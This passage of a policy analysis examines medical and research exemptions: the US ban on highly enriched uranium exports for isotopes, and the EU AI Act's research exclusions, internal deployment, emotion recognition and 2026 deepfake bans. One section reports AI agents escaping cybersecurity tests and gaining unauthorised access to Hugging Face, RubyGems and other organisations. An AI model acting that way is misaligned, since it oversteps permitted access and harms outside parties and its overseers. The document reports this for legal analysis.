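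Edward Markey, a Democrat, wrote a bill to end the exports and subsidise American production, and the Republican Fred Upton co-sponsored it, AIP reported. The House passed it in November 2009 by 400 votes to 17. It stalled in the Senate, but Congress adopted a version as the American Medical Isotopes Production Act of 2012, which became law on 2 January 2013.

The act set the ban to take effect after seven years. The energy secretary could postpone it by up to six years by certifying that the world was not producing enough molybdenum-99 without highly enriched uranium. Once the ban applied, the government could suspend it only in a critical shortage, with the approval of Congress, and for at most 12 months.

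The cut-off was conditional, because the ban could not start until the energy and health secretaries jointly certified that patients had enough isotopes without the exports. If they had delayed certification, the exports could have continued. An inhaler exemption, by contrast, expired if governments did nothing.

When the seven years ended, the energy secretary found the supply insufficient and postponed the ban. The Department of Energy's *Exports of U.S-Origin Highly Enriched Uranium for Medical Isotope Production* (2020) limited the delay to two years, although the law allowed six. After an outside market analysis, the two secretaries signed the joint certification in December 2021, and the ban took effect on 2 January 2022, according to the Department of Energy's *Exports of U.S.-Origin Highly Enriched Uranium (HEU) for Medical Isotope Production* (2021).

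By then the South African and Dutch producers had converted to low-enriched targets, which the Australian producer had always used. The Belgian producer finished converting in March 2023, so all the major producers now use low-enriched targets, according to NNSA, the Energy Department's nuclear security agency.

The change cost public money. Physics Today's *DOE medical isotope campaign nears completion* (2022) reports that the Department of Energy had given $256 million to seven prospective American producers and another $152 million to national laboratories to support them. Three of the seven companies gave up, and in early 2022 only one was producing. In a statement released by the University of Texas at Austin (2021), Kuperman credited these subsidies, the laws of 1992 and 2012, and Argonne's research on new targets.

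### The uranium that still crosses the Atlantic

The ban covers uranium for medical targets but not for reactor fuel. The last export licence for targets before the ban, issued in 2020, was for 4.5 kg. Belgium's BR2 reactor, which produces about a quarter of the world's molybdenum-99, burns 20 to 30 kg of highly enriched uranium a year as fuel, according to Kuperman. *Belgian BR2 reactor prepares conversion to LEU fuel* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2026) records that American officials approved another shipment for the reactor in May 2023, after the ban had begun.

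BR2's operator had promised to convert the reactor by 2026. *Operating Reactor on Lower Enriched Nuclear Fuel* (Hale, 2026) reports that it has now submitted its safety case and hopes for approval in 2027. A research reactor in Grenoble, France, was not due to switch until 2031. BR2's delay has technical causes, since its operators rearrange the core for different experiments and have to show that the new fuel is safe in every arrangement. But the delay also means that Congress closed the medical exemption while a larger flow of the same material continued, some of it to a reactor that makes the same isotopes.

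### What made closing them possible

| Exemption | Substitute | Who had to renew or approve it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs in inhalers | Other propellant gases | Member governments, after a panel's review | Ended after 2015 |
| Methyl bromide, critical uses | Other pesticides and methods | Member governments, after a panel's review | One country left in 2024 |
| Methyl bromide, traded goods | For some goods | Nobody | Continues |
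| Uranium for medical targets | Low-enriched targets | The American nuclear regulator, for each licence | Ended in January 2022 |
| Uranium for reactor fuel | Low-enriched fuel, not yet ready for some reactors | The American nuclear regulator, for each licence | Continues for some reactors |

Both exemptions that were closed had a substitute for the banned material, a requirement to reapply, an outside reviewer and an end date. The substitute seems to have mattered most. Congress loosened the uranium rule when very few isotopes were made with low-enriched uranium, and the energy secretary postponed the ban when supplies were still short. A sunset clause is unlikely to survive if patients would lose a test or a medicine when it takes effect.

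But a substitute is not enough by itself. Argonne had endorsed low-enriched uranium before 2005, and companies still hesitated because of the cost. A deadline gave them a reason to pay for conversion, and government money made it easier. For the inhalers, the yearly applications created similar pressure, because each government had to explain again why it still needed CFCs.

Outside review was strongest under the Montreal Protocol. For medical isotopes, by contrast, the Energy Department supplied the uranium, was responsible for reducing its use and helped decide when exports should stop. The National Research Council's study provided some outside review by establishing, before Congress set a deadline, that producers could meet one.

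Both successes concerned physical materials with a few large suppliers. They show that medical exemptions do not always grow, but two cases are too few to estimate how often sunset clauses work.

### Whether AI research has substitutes

A patient with a new inhaler gets the same drug without the old gas. AI researchers can make a similar substitution when the risky material is only an input. A team studying errors in face recognition could use computer-generated faces, or photographs of volunteers who gave consent, instead of pictures copied from the internet. Computer-generated faces are an imperfect substitute, because image generators usually learn from real photographs, and a system that does well on artificial faces may do worse on real ones. Researchers could also try out a manipulative chatbot on simulated users first, but they would eventually need to test it on real people to learn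 how people react.

No such replacement exists when researchers are studying the dangerous system itself, as when they test whether an image generator will produce abuse images. Safer methods were similarly limited during the 2014 pause on virus research, because Kawaoka's group still planned to check its findings on live virus.

A fixed end date therefore suits an exemption for research data better than one for safety testing, which people will need for as long as anyone builds such systems. For data, legislators could borrow from the 2005 uranium law and define in advance when a substitute is good enough. For example, an exemption for real face photographs might end once systems trained on artificial faces came within a stated margin of accuracy for every age group, as measured by someone other than the exempt laboratories.

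## Research exclusions in the EU AI Act

The research exclusions in the AI Act have no end date and require no application, unlike the exemption for asthma inhalers. A developer decides for itself that its work is research and proceeds. Some legal scholars think the exclusions will shelter commercial projects, while others think they fail to protect ordinary academic research.

### Two exclusions and a recital

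Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models, along with their output, from the Act if someone developed them specifically for scientific research and development and put them into service for that "sole purpose". If astronomers build a model to sort telescope images and use it for nothing else, the Act does not apply to it.

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on any system or model before someone places it on the market or puts it into service, even if the goal is a commercial product. A company writing software to rank job applicants has no duties under the Act while only its developers are working on it.

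This second exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which means trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. Wernick and Meding explain that a developer testing a high-risk system this way must either meet the Act's conditions for such tests, which include a written plan, or work in a regulatory sandbox, a trial scheme that the authorities supervise.

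Recital 25, a paragraph of the Act's preamble, helps to interpret both articles but is not binding. It links Article 2(8) to "product-oriented" research and adds that a system resulting from such research must comply once it is released. Any AI system that people use for research stays under the Act unless it meets the sole-purpose test. Under the recital, researchers should also follow recognised ethical and professional standards.

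The Act defines neither scientific nor product-oriented research, and no definition elsewhere in EU law governs AI. The EU's chemicals regulation defines research for its own purposes, so *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026) slightly overstates the gap when it says that no EU law defines research in its binding provisions.

### Four combinations of development and use

Article 2(6) has two conditions, so there are four possible cases:

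| Developed only for research? | Put into service only for research? | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | Yes, from release or first use |
| No | Yes | Probably, but this is unclear |
| No | No | Yes, from release or first use |

If a university develops a model for research and a company later sells it to hospitals, the Act applies to the model when the company releases it. Otherwise, companies could avoid the rules for any product by first developing it in a laboratory.

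It is unclear whether the exclusion covers a general tool that a laboratory uses only for research. Suppose psychologists build a commercial language model into a system for studying how people respond to persuasion. Nobody developed the model specifically for research, so recital 25 suggests that it stays under the Act. But the psychologists did develop the surrounding system for research. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, points out that Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models", so it might be enough for one of the two to qualify.

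Recital 109 also supports the psychologists' position. It would exempt people who "develop or use" models for scientific research from the duties of general-purpose model providers, which suggests that research use alone is enough. Pistillo doubts that EU courts would accept this reading, because they do not let a recital override an article.

The uncertainty is most serious for banned systems, because the bans cover use as well as sale. Wernick and Meding argue that courts should read the research exclusion narrowly, because legislators put people's safety and rights ahead of innovation when they wrote the bans. Under that reading, a laboratory that studies a banned system made by someone else could be liable for using it. This would be strange, since the laboratory could lawfully build a copy of a harmful product but not examine the original.

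The risk is probably smaller than it sounds, because several bans cover only particular settings or harmful effects. For example, the Act forbids inferring emotions in workplaces and schools, so it may not forbid a laboratory from testing emotion-recognition software on paid volunteers.

### The case that the exclusions are too wide

Colonna, a legal scholar cited by both Yew and colleagues and Wernick and Meding, has examined the research exclusion as an opportunity for regulatory arbitrage, which means moving an activity into the legal category with the lightest rules. One difficulty Colonna raises is that universities and companies often do AI research together, which makes it hard to say when science becomes product development.

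For example, a university and a recruitment company might build a system that ranks job applicants. The university wants to publish a study of bias, and the company wants to sell the system. If the company's plans count, research is not the system's sole purpose, and the university loses the exclusion too. If only the university's plans count, the company can benefit from the exclusion even though its aim is commercial.

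While the two partners are only developing the system, it hardly matters which answer is right, because Article 2(8) already excludes work before release. A company gains from calling its work scientific mainly when it wants to start using the system without complying with the Act. It might use the system internally, or use it on members of the public and call this an experiment.

Critics quoted by Yew and colleagues had the public version in mind when they warned of "in-the-wild" experiments. Article 2(8) partly addresses that concern by excluding real-world testing from its exemption. But Article 2(6) has no such limit, and it expressly exempts systems put into service. A university could therefore argue that it may run an experimental grading system in real schools for a year if it built the system only for that study.

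The words "sole purpose" in the research exclusion offer some protection. If teachers use the AI system's grades to decide which pupils move up, the system no longer serves only research, and the exclusion no longer applies. The claim of research is much stronger if the grades go only to the researchers. But the AI Act does not require anyone to check this beforehand, and its call for ethical standards appears only in a recital. Data protection law and the university's ethics board may be the only real safeguards.

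Besides relabelling commercial work as research, a company could keep its research closed, according to Yew and colleagues. It might publish papers without the code needed to repeat the work, or findings that only companies with similar hardware can use. It could attract leading scientists by promising academic freedom, patent their discoveries and start selling products once competitors have fallen behind. Colonna considers it "inequitable" to rely on the exclusion for research whose results the public will never see.

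Closed research mostly harms competition and does not in itself expose anyone to an unsafe system. Leakage from research into products is more dangerous, as the spread of research photographs into face recognition showed. The Act partly addresses this by requiring products to comply on release even if they began as exempt research. But the developer of a high-risk system must also document its data and design choices, and a team that worked under the exclusion for two years may have kept no such records. It would then have to reconstruct them or start again.

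All these strategies remain hypothetical. Yew and colleagues wrote in 2025, before most of the Act's duties applied, so the lack of documented cases is weak evidence either way.

### The case that they are too narrow

Wernick and Meding think the exclusions fail when academics share their work. Article 2(6) mentions putting a system into service but not placing it on the market. Machine learning researchers routinely upload their models to public sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, and major conferences encourage this so that others can check the results. An upload can count as placing a model on the market, so a research group could lose the exclusion by following its field's normal practice.

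If a research group publishes a model that belongs to a high-risk system, the group must manage risks throughout the system's life, document its data, and maintain cybersecurity after publication. A small team whose members will soon move to other jobs can hardly do this. Adding an online demonstration may make matters worse, because a model with a user interface counts as an AI system, and the Act's high-risk duties apply to systems. A company that publishes too early could bring its whole project under the Act, even if it always intended to comply before selling anything.

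The Act's separate exemption for open-source software does not solve the problem because it excludes high-risk systems, banned systems, and general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models.

A good reply to this argument is that placing on the market requires commercial activity, and a university that gives away a model to support a paper does not seem to be engaged in commerce. The Commission's guide to EU product rules says that non-profit bodies can engage in commercial activity, depending on factors such as how regularly they supply products and why, but that occasional supply by charities and hobbyists does not count.

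Wernick and Meding would read "commercial" to include professional activity, because the Act also protects fundamental rights and applies to public bodies. That reading is possible, but it goes far beyond the word's usual meaning. If courts reject it, most purely academic publishing is safe, and the problem mainly affects company laboratories and joint projects.

Wernick and Meding accept that enforcement is unlikely to focus on research bodies, but they worry more that university lawyers may advise against publishing when the rules are unclear. In the meantime, they suggest that researchers publish models without the surrounding system, state that the intended purpose is scientific research, or use licences that restrict dangerous uses. They do not promise that any of these would work. Licence terms like these are hard to enforce, as the MegaFace licence showed.

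The drug industry claims more confidently that research on medicines is exempt. This is plausible for a tool that a company builds to find promising molecules and uses only in its laboratory. Recital 25 refers to product-oriented research "regarding AI systems or models", which suggests that the product in question is the AI and not the drug. This weakens a possible objection that the company's research is product-oriented because it wants to sell a drug.

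The claim is weaker for general software that the company buys, since nobody developed it specifically for research. Whether the exclusion applies will often make little difference, because a tool for choosing molecules is usually neither banned nor high-risk. It matters more when the software is meant to become part of a medical device, because the Act can impose its high-risk duties on such software.

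### Using an unreleased model for AI research

A company can also keep its best model to itself and use it to develop the next one. Pistillo, of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, which looks for dangerous behaviour in models, studies this as a form of internal deployment. A model is deployed internally when it is available only within the company that built it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. During such a period, the most capable model in existence may be one that no outsider can examine, and the company may be using it to build a more capable one.

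California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, expressly requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models. The EU AI Act never mentions internal deployment by name. Pistillo considers arguments on both sides and concludes that the Act probably covers it in most cases, although he calls the question open.

The case for coverage has five steps:

1. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for the company's own use in the EU, and the definition of an AI system does not distinguish internal systems from public ones.
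2. General-purpose models need a further argument, because the Act covers them only once a company has placed them on the market.
3. Recital 97 supplies that argument. If a company builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. A model needs tools and access to computers to do research, so in practice it will be part of a system.
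4. Article 2(8) no longer helps the company, because it covers only the work done before staff start using the system.
5. Article 2(6) does not help either, because research meant to improve the company's next model is product-oriented and not scientific.

The last step depends on the distinction between scientific and product-oriented research, which the Act does not define, so Pistillo borrows definitions from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. REACH defines scientific research as research done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, and product-oriented research as research aimed at developing a product or improving its production.

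Under this distinction, training a small model with a deliberate flaw and studying how the flaw behaves would count as scientific research, as would much work on how models compute their answers. Improving the training process for commercial models, or using a company's chips more efficiently, would be product-oriented.

Pistillo recognises the weaknesses of this comparison. Scale is a poor guide to whether a project is research, since the Large Hadron Collider is enormous and nobody doubts that its purpose is scientific. EU data protection law also sets no limit on the scale of research. Purpose is an imperfect test too, because a general discovery about how networks learn may end up in every later product.

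### Testing the two readings

Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act excludes from its definition of a general-purpose AI model any models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A company could argue that its unreleased model falls under this exclusion, so it is not yet a general-purpose model and the Act's duties for such models do not apply.

Recital 97 supports this side too. Besides the rule about building a model into a system, it repeats that the definition should not cover models used solely for research and development before release. It also exempts a model that a company develops and uses for purely internal processes, as long as these do not affect people's rights and are not essential to providing a product or service to others. Pistillo mentions this last condition only in a footnote, but it could decide many cases. If a model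 writes much of the code for the company's next product, it is hard to call its work inessential.

An example shows where the two readings differ. Suppose a company has engineers in California and Paris, and all of them use an unreleased model to find faster ways to train its successor:

- On the reading that favours coverage, the Paris office has put a system into service for product-oriented research, so the Act applies.
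- On the opposite reading, the model is still in research before release, so its developer has no duties yet.
- If the Paris office also uses the model to screen job applicants, research is no longer its sole purpose and people's rights are affected, so the company would struggle to stay outside the Act on either reading.
- If the company built the model only to study how deception arises in AI, and uses it for nothing else, both readings exclude it.

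The readings therefore part over research that improves the company's own products, which is also the research with the most commercial value.

The purpose of the Act favours covering internal use. As Pistillo points out, it would be odd to regulate internal systems built on narrow models while ignoring those built on the most capable ones. The text supports this less clearly. The argument is strongest for systems, but a research assistant for engineers is unlikely to be a banned or high-risk system, so covering it would bring few duties. The most important duties here, to assess and reduce systemic risk, apply to models, and for models the argument depends on recital 97. Pistillo himself rejects the broad reading of recital 109 because recitals cannot override articles. He can answer that recital 97 only explains a term in the articles, but a company's lawyers would say that it contradicts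 Article 3(63).

He also offers a reading that avoids the recital, in which "placing on the market" includes supplying a model for use in the company's own business. He concedes that this reading strains the phrase's ordinary meaning and would remove most of the difference between "placing on the market" and "putting into service".

Even if courts accept that the Act covers internal models, it may not cover those used outside the EU. The Act counts a company's own use only "in the Union", so a company might avoid coverage by keeping an internal model away from its European staff. The Act also applies to foreign systems whose output people use in the EU, so it could cover a model whose research results an American laboratory sends to colleagues in Paris. But Yew and colleagues suggest that companies might avoid this rule by having a person outside the EU turn the output into a decision or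 a report, and then arguing that only the person's work entered the EU.

### Models that escape from tests

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems. In its technical report, OpenAI attributed the broadest confirmed role to an "internal-only research model", according to Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, and Google reported a similar incident with a Gemini model.

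The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has had the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Office found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) was the first to report this.

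Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes. An unnamed Commission official agreed that the AI Office would not enforce the Act during testing, but said it becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report, adds that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

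The comparison explains why someone should have authority over such tests, but it is less convincing as an interpretation of the Act. A model developer's duties begin when it supplies the model, and a model that escapes has not been supplied. The rule on real-world testing does not clearly apply either, because it covers testing a system for its intended purpose, and OpenAI did not intend to test its agents on Hugging Face.

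The Commission has a better argument for models that a company does release. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Soares (2026) reports that the Commission told Tech Policy Press that developers of advanced models must deal with systemic risks from the start of the main training run until the model's retirement. This is consistent with Article 2(8) if releasing a model makes the developer answerable for what it did earlier. The Commission has also acknowledged, Soares reports, that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about a May incident in which escaped models reached the software service RubyGems. If the Act required that report, at least some duties already apply to models that are still being tested.

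This leaves open whether the Act covers a research model that OpenAI never releases. The Commission would still have to rely on an argument like Pistillo's from recital 97 or on voluntary commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, in which signatories promise to report serious incidents and reassess risks after them.

Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open as early as December 2026 and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The dispute is over whether the companies' tests, which were genuine, stay exempt after harming outsiders. Nobody has accused the companies of inventing a research purpose.

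### The Commission's promised guidance

When the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in late 2025, it recognised the need for guidelines on applying Articles 2(6) and 2(8). Wernick and Meding note that medical research made them urgent. In January 2026, Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026) listed the guidance planned for the year and recorded requests for clarity on the research exemptions, particularly for pre-clinical research and the development of medical products.

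The Commission began publishing draft guidance on parts of the Act in May, starting with the transparency rules, according to NSF's *Draft guidance on the implementation of the EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689)* (2026). The Commission does not appear to have published the guidelines on research by early December 2026.

Wernick and Meding want the Commission to explain when academic publishing triggers the Act's duties, how a model differs from a system, whether a licence can restrict a model to research, and how far the exclusions cover banned systems. Clear answers would help universities, even though guidelines do not bind courts. The answers would help less with internal deployment unless the Commission also explained what counts as scientific research.

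Legislators may define scientific research first. Wyber expects that if they agree on a definition for the GDPR, it could become a reference point for other EU laws. The Commission's proposed wording would let scientific research serve a commercial interest. If courts applied that idea to the AI Act, a company that uses an unreleased model to improve its products could more easily call the work scientific. The distinction that Pistillo's argument depends on would then be harder to defend.

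## Medical and safety exceptions to the EU's banned AI practices

The AI Act lets employers use AI to infer their staff's emotions only for "medical or safety reasons", but it does not define that phrase or scientific research. The European Commission has tried to clarify the phrase in guidelines. When legislators added two bans to Article 5 in 2026, they described the permitted uses more carefully but put much of the detail in non-binding recitals.

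### Emotion recognition at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, unless they are intended for "medical or safety reasons". The Commission's 2021 proposal did not include this ban. The European Parliament added it in its 2023 amendments, according to *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, a Wolters Kluwer legal analysis.

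Legislators doubted that emotion recognition works, because people express feelings differently across cultures and situations. They also worried about staff and students, who are in a weak position to refuse it. The doubt about reliability is hard to reconcile with the medical exception, because a doctor has little reason to trust the software if it cannot tell whether a clerk is angry.

The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, the guidelines of February 2025, read the exception narrowly:

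- A therapeutic use qualifies only if the system is a medical device with a CE mark, by which the manufacturer declares that it meets EU requirements.
- General monitoring of stress or wellbeing does not qualify, and neither does software for detecting burnout or depression at work or in education.
- Safety means protecting life and health. It does not include protecting property from theft or fraud.
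- The use must be strictly necessary, with limits on its duration, its scale and the people it covers. The employer's own needs do not count, and the employer must consider less intrusive methods.
- Nobody may use the data for another purpose.

The rule on certified devices partly addresses the doubt about reliability, because a manufacturer needs evidence that a medical device works. The Commission also suggests getting a written expert opinion on each use beforehand. That would make it harder for employers to approve their own uses, but the Commission offers it only as an example of a safeguard and does not say the expert must be independent of the employer.

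None of these limits is in Article 5 itself. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The rule on certified devices looks the most open to challenge, because Article 5 refers to medical reasons, not medical devices. The Commission itself accepts that a system is medical if it assists autistic employees or improves accessibility for blind people, and does not say whether it needs a CE mark. The limit on reusing data is more secure, because EU data protection law already restricts new uses of personal data.

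The Act treats permitted emotion recognition as high-risk, so an employer that relies on the exception still has duties under it. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties for this category to 2 December 2027. Until then, the exception gives employers almost as much freedom under the Act as an exclusion would. They must tell people that the system is in use and obey data protection and labour law, but they do not have to meet the Act's requirements on matters such as human oversight.

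### What the ban leaves out

Some suppliers do not need the exception, because the ban is narrower than it seems. Under recital 18, pain and fatigue are physical states, not emotions, so a system that detects fatigue in pilots is outside the ban. The Act does not classify stress. Wolters Kluwer infers from the guidelines that the Commission treats it as an emotion, but stress, like fatigue, has both physical and mental symptoms. A supplier could measure much the same signals and call the result fatigue.

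The Commission reads the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, so text analysis is also exempt. Under this reading, a company may scan its employees' emails for anger but may not infer anger from the way they type. The article itself does not mention biometric data. The Commission took this condition from the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system, so that the ban would match the Act's other rules on such systems. Here its interpretation helps employers, and a court could reject it.

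The guidelines also allow a broadcaster to count how often its presenters smile, since a smile is only a visible expression. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, has warned the Dutch data protection authority that suppliers could pass off emotion recognition as the detection of expressions. A supermarket might have software count its cashiers' smiles and leave a manager to decide who is unhappy. The Commission would apply the ban if the supermarket used the smiles to infer emotions, but the supermarket could argue that the manager, not the software, inferred them.

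Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* identifies other gaps. The definition of an emotion recognition system includes "intentions", but the ban mentions only emotions, so it is unclear whether an employer may use video calls to predict who plans to resign. The Commission favours a broad reading of the ban. It is also unclear whether the ban covers products that detect emotions as a secondary function, such as a meeting transcription tool that also detects speakers' moods.

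The Commission has added an exception that is not in the article. It would let call centre staff use emotion recognition for personal training if the results never reach the people responsible for personnel decisions and have no effect on the job.

The supplier's stated purpose creates another loophole, because the exception depends on the system's intended use. A company can write "for safety use only" in its manual and sell the product to offices. The guidelines call for an objective assessment of need, so this phrase should not be enough, and an employer who misuses the product breaks the ban on use. But an inspector who looks only at the manual would find nothing wrong. National governments can close some of these gaps, since the Act lets them protect workers more strictly. The Commission says they could even forbid emotion recognition at work for medical purposes.

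### Three examples

Suppose a building company gives its crane operators a headband that reads brain signals. The EU's workplace safety agency has published a case study of a similar device, which detects fatigue and warns workers who nod off. If the headband detects only fatigue, the ban does not apply. If it also scores attention, Wolters Kluwer would treat attention as a mental state covered by the ban, so the company would need the safety exception.

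The company has a good case for the safety exception, because a distracted operator could drop a load on someone, and the guidelines allow monitoring concentration around dangerous machines. It would still have to consider whether shorter shifts would work as well, and it could not use the scores to set bonuses. The exception would not apply if the company gave the same headbands to its accountants.

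A call centre has a much weaker case for using software that scores its operators' stress from their voices, even if the supplier advertises it as a health product. Under the Commission's interpretation, this is illegal because general stress monitoring is not medical and nobody's life is at risk. The centre may score its customers' anger, for instance to help staff cope with difficult calls, but it must prevent the software from scoring the operators on the same line. It could probably also analyse transcripts of the operators' speech, since these are text.

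Data protection law may still stop the call centre. In 2022, before the AI Act existed, the Hungarian data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken the GDPR by using AI to recognise customers' and employees' emotions from their voices. It ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The GDPR has no general exception for "safety reasons".

In the third example, a psychiatrist at a university clinic examines a student who has asked for help, using a certified clinical tool that checks a person's face and voice for signs of depression. Under the guidelines, the ban does not cover emotion recognition by medical practitioners during an examination. But the guidelines also state that a system intended to detect depression in an educational institution remains illegal.

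The two statements are compatible if the first is about treating a patient and the second is about an institution monitoring its students. On that reading, the psychiatrist may use the certified device, but the university may not make every first-year student take a test with it. The psychiatrist also may not pass a score to the examinations office. In the American device cases, a medical label alone did little to limit later use. The Commission is stricter because it also considers who uses the device and why, although the guidelines would be clearer if they included this example.

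### Medical treatment and the ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that harmfully exploit people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation. Legislators put a medical exception to these bans in the preamble rather than in either provision.

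Under *Recital 29*, reproduced by the European Commission, the bans should leave lawful medical practice alone, including physical rehabilitation and psychological care for mental illness. The treatment must follow the law and medical standards, for example by obtaining explicit consent from the patient or a legal representative. An earlier draft would have put an exemption in the article itself, for approved therapeutic uses with specific informed consent.

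The recital often makes no difference, because a treatment that is unlikely to cause significant harm is not banned anyway. It matters more when a treatment carries a serious risk. For example, a therapist might use hidden images to treat a severe phobia, knowing that some patients will become very distressed. The therapist could rely on the patient's consent and on accepted medical practice.

The Commission is more permissive outside medicine. For example, it considers it lawful for a therapeutic chatbot to use subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the long-term benefits outweigh temporary discomfort. It does not mention a doctor, a certified device or consent in this example. An app company may therefore be able to cite wellbeing as a reason to influence people without their awareness, even though an employer cannot cite it as a reason to read their emotions.

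The Commission can point out that the manipulation ban requires significant harm, while the emotion recognition ban does not. But the company selling the app will be the first to decide whether the benefits outweigh the discomfort. The harm condition does set a limit, since a support tool for people with mental disabilities would be illegal if it manipulated them into buying expensive, useless mental health products.

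### Exceptions for face and body data

Article 5(1)(e), which bans the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or security cameras to build face recognition databases, leaves room for work that researchers often do. In its guidelines, the Commission says the ban does not cover collections that developers use only to train or test models without identifying anyone. But the Bundesnetzagentur, following the same guidelines, says the ban applies if a database can be used for face recognition, even if it also has other uses. The MegaFace dataset would have been a hard case, since researchers collected the photographs for training and testing, but someone else could have used them to identify people.

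Article 5(1)(g) bans systems that infer characteristics such as race or religion from a person's biometric data, but it allows developers to label or filter "lawfully acquired" data sets, for example to check that a set of faces represents all groups equally. This exception depends on how the developer got the data, which an inspector can check more easily than the developer's purpose.

A related provision in the Digital Omnibus, Article 4a, lets developers use sensitive personal data to find and correct bias, but only if other data, including artificial or anonymous data, would not work. They must keep the data from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. These limits are in the binding text, while the limit on reusing emotion data is only in the guidelines.

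### The 2026 bans and their medical exemptions

In early 2026, users of Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X, generated thousands of nude images of people, including minors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). The resulting bans started to apply on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

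One ban covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity. It applies unless the person has given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". The other covers child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic material according to the amending law's preamble, so it can apply even when no real child is depicted.

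A supplier breaks these bans if its system is intended to make such material. It also breaks them if it lacks adequate safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly make such material without significant technical changes. Safeguards can include filters, training the system to refuse, and a way for people to report abuse.

This second route to liability makes a medical pretext much harder to use. If a company sold an "anatomy simulator for medical students" that undressed any portrait a customer uploaded, the label would not protect it from liability, because liability also depends on what the system readily produces. Undressing tools need very little from the user. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, describes one that provides the first few images for free and asks for only an email address and an ordinary portrait.

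Recital 12 allows medical images made with consent, as well as "exceptional use" by medical professionals to diagnose and treat patients who cannot consent, in line with medical and data protection law. A surgeon could use AI to model an unconscious patient's injured chest before an operation, but a cosmetic clinic could not take photographs from social media and show strangers how they would look after breast surgery, because the clinic could have asked them for consent.

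But the article itself does not mention unconscious patients. Read literally, it bans the surgeon's image because the patient did not consent, and a recital cannot override an article. A court would have good reason to protect the surgeon, since the legislators' intention is plain, but an explicit exception for unconscious patients in the article would have removed the risk of a literal reading.

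### Testing for child abuse material

The ban on systems that generate child abuse material refers, in the article itself, to the "without right" defence in national law. Recital 13 gives the example of "legitimate use" of a system in red-teaming (deliberately trying to make it misbehave) to check whether it complies with the ban.

The example defines the purpose of testing precisely, but not who may do it. It requires no licence or advance notice and sets no rules for storing or destroying the results. Someone caught with illegal images could claim to have been testing a model. A criminal court would then decide whether the work was legitimate, so testers would not have the final say. But an honest tester would also have to wait for a court to learn whether the defence applies, and the answer may vary from country to country.

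It is also unclear whether organisations may generate abuse images to train detection software. In 2025 the Commission called this practice legitimate and essential to children's safety, but it was discussing the ban on exploiting vulnerable people. Recital 13 does not mention training detectors. Its examples are not exhaustive, so the work may still be lawful, but organisations would have to look for permission in national law.

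Recital 12 has no similar provision for testing whether a system will make nude pictures of adults. Testers can reasonably use photographs of consenting adults instead. Children cannot give valid consent to sexual images, so testers working on child abuse material need a legal defence.

### Comparing the wording of 2024 and 2026

| | Emotion recognition (2024) | Patients who cannot consent (2026) | Testing for child abuse material (2026) |
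|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted purpose | "Medical or safety reasons" | Diagnosis and treatment | Checking compliance with the ban |
| Who may rely on it | Not specified | Medical professionals | Depends on national law |
| Where it appears | Article | Recital | Defence in the article, testing in a recital |
| Approval needed under the Act | None | None | None |

The 2026 text rules out false medical claims more effectively than the 2024 text. To rely on the exemption for patients, a company would need a doctor, a patient, a diagnosis or treatment, and a reason why the patient could not consent. An outsider can check each in hospital records. Under the 2024 text, a company can argue that an ordinary stress monitor serves a medical reason, and a regulator has to rely on non-binding guidelines to rebut this.

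More precise wording was also easier to write in 2026, because doctors need AI-generated images of unconscious patients' intimate parts in only a few situations. Safety at work covers everything from cranes to chemical plants, so a list of permitted jobs would soon have been incomplete. Legislators could still have put the Commission's general conditions into the article, such as strict necessity and the limit on reusing data, because these do not depend on the industry.

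### Objections from both sides

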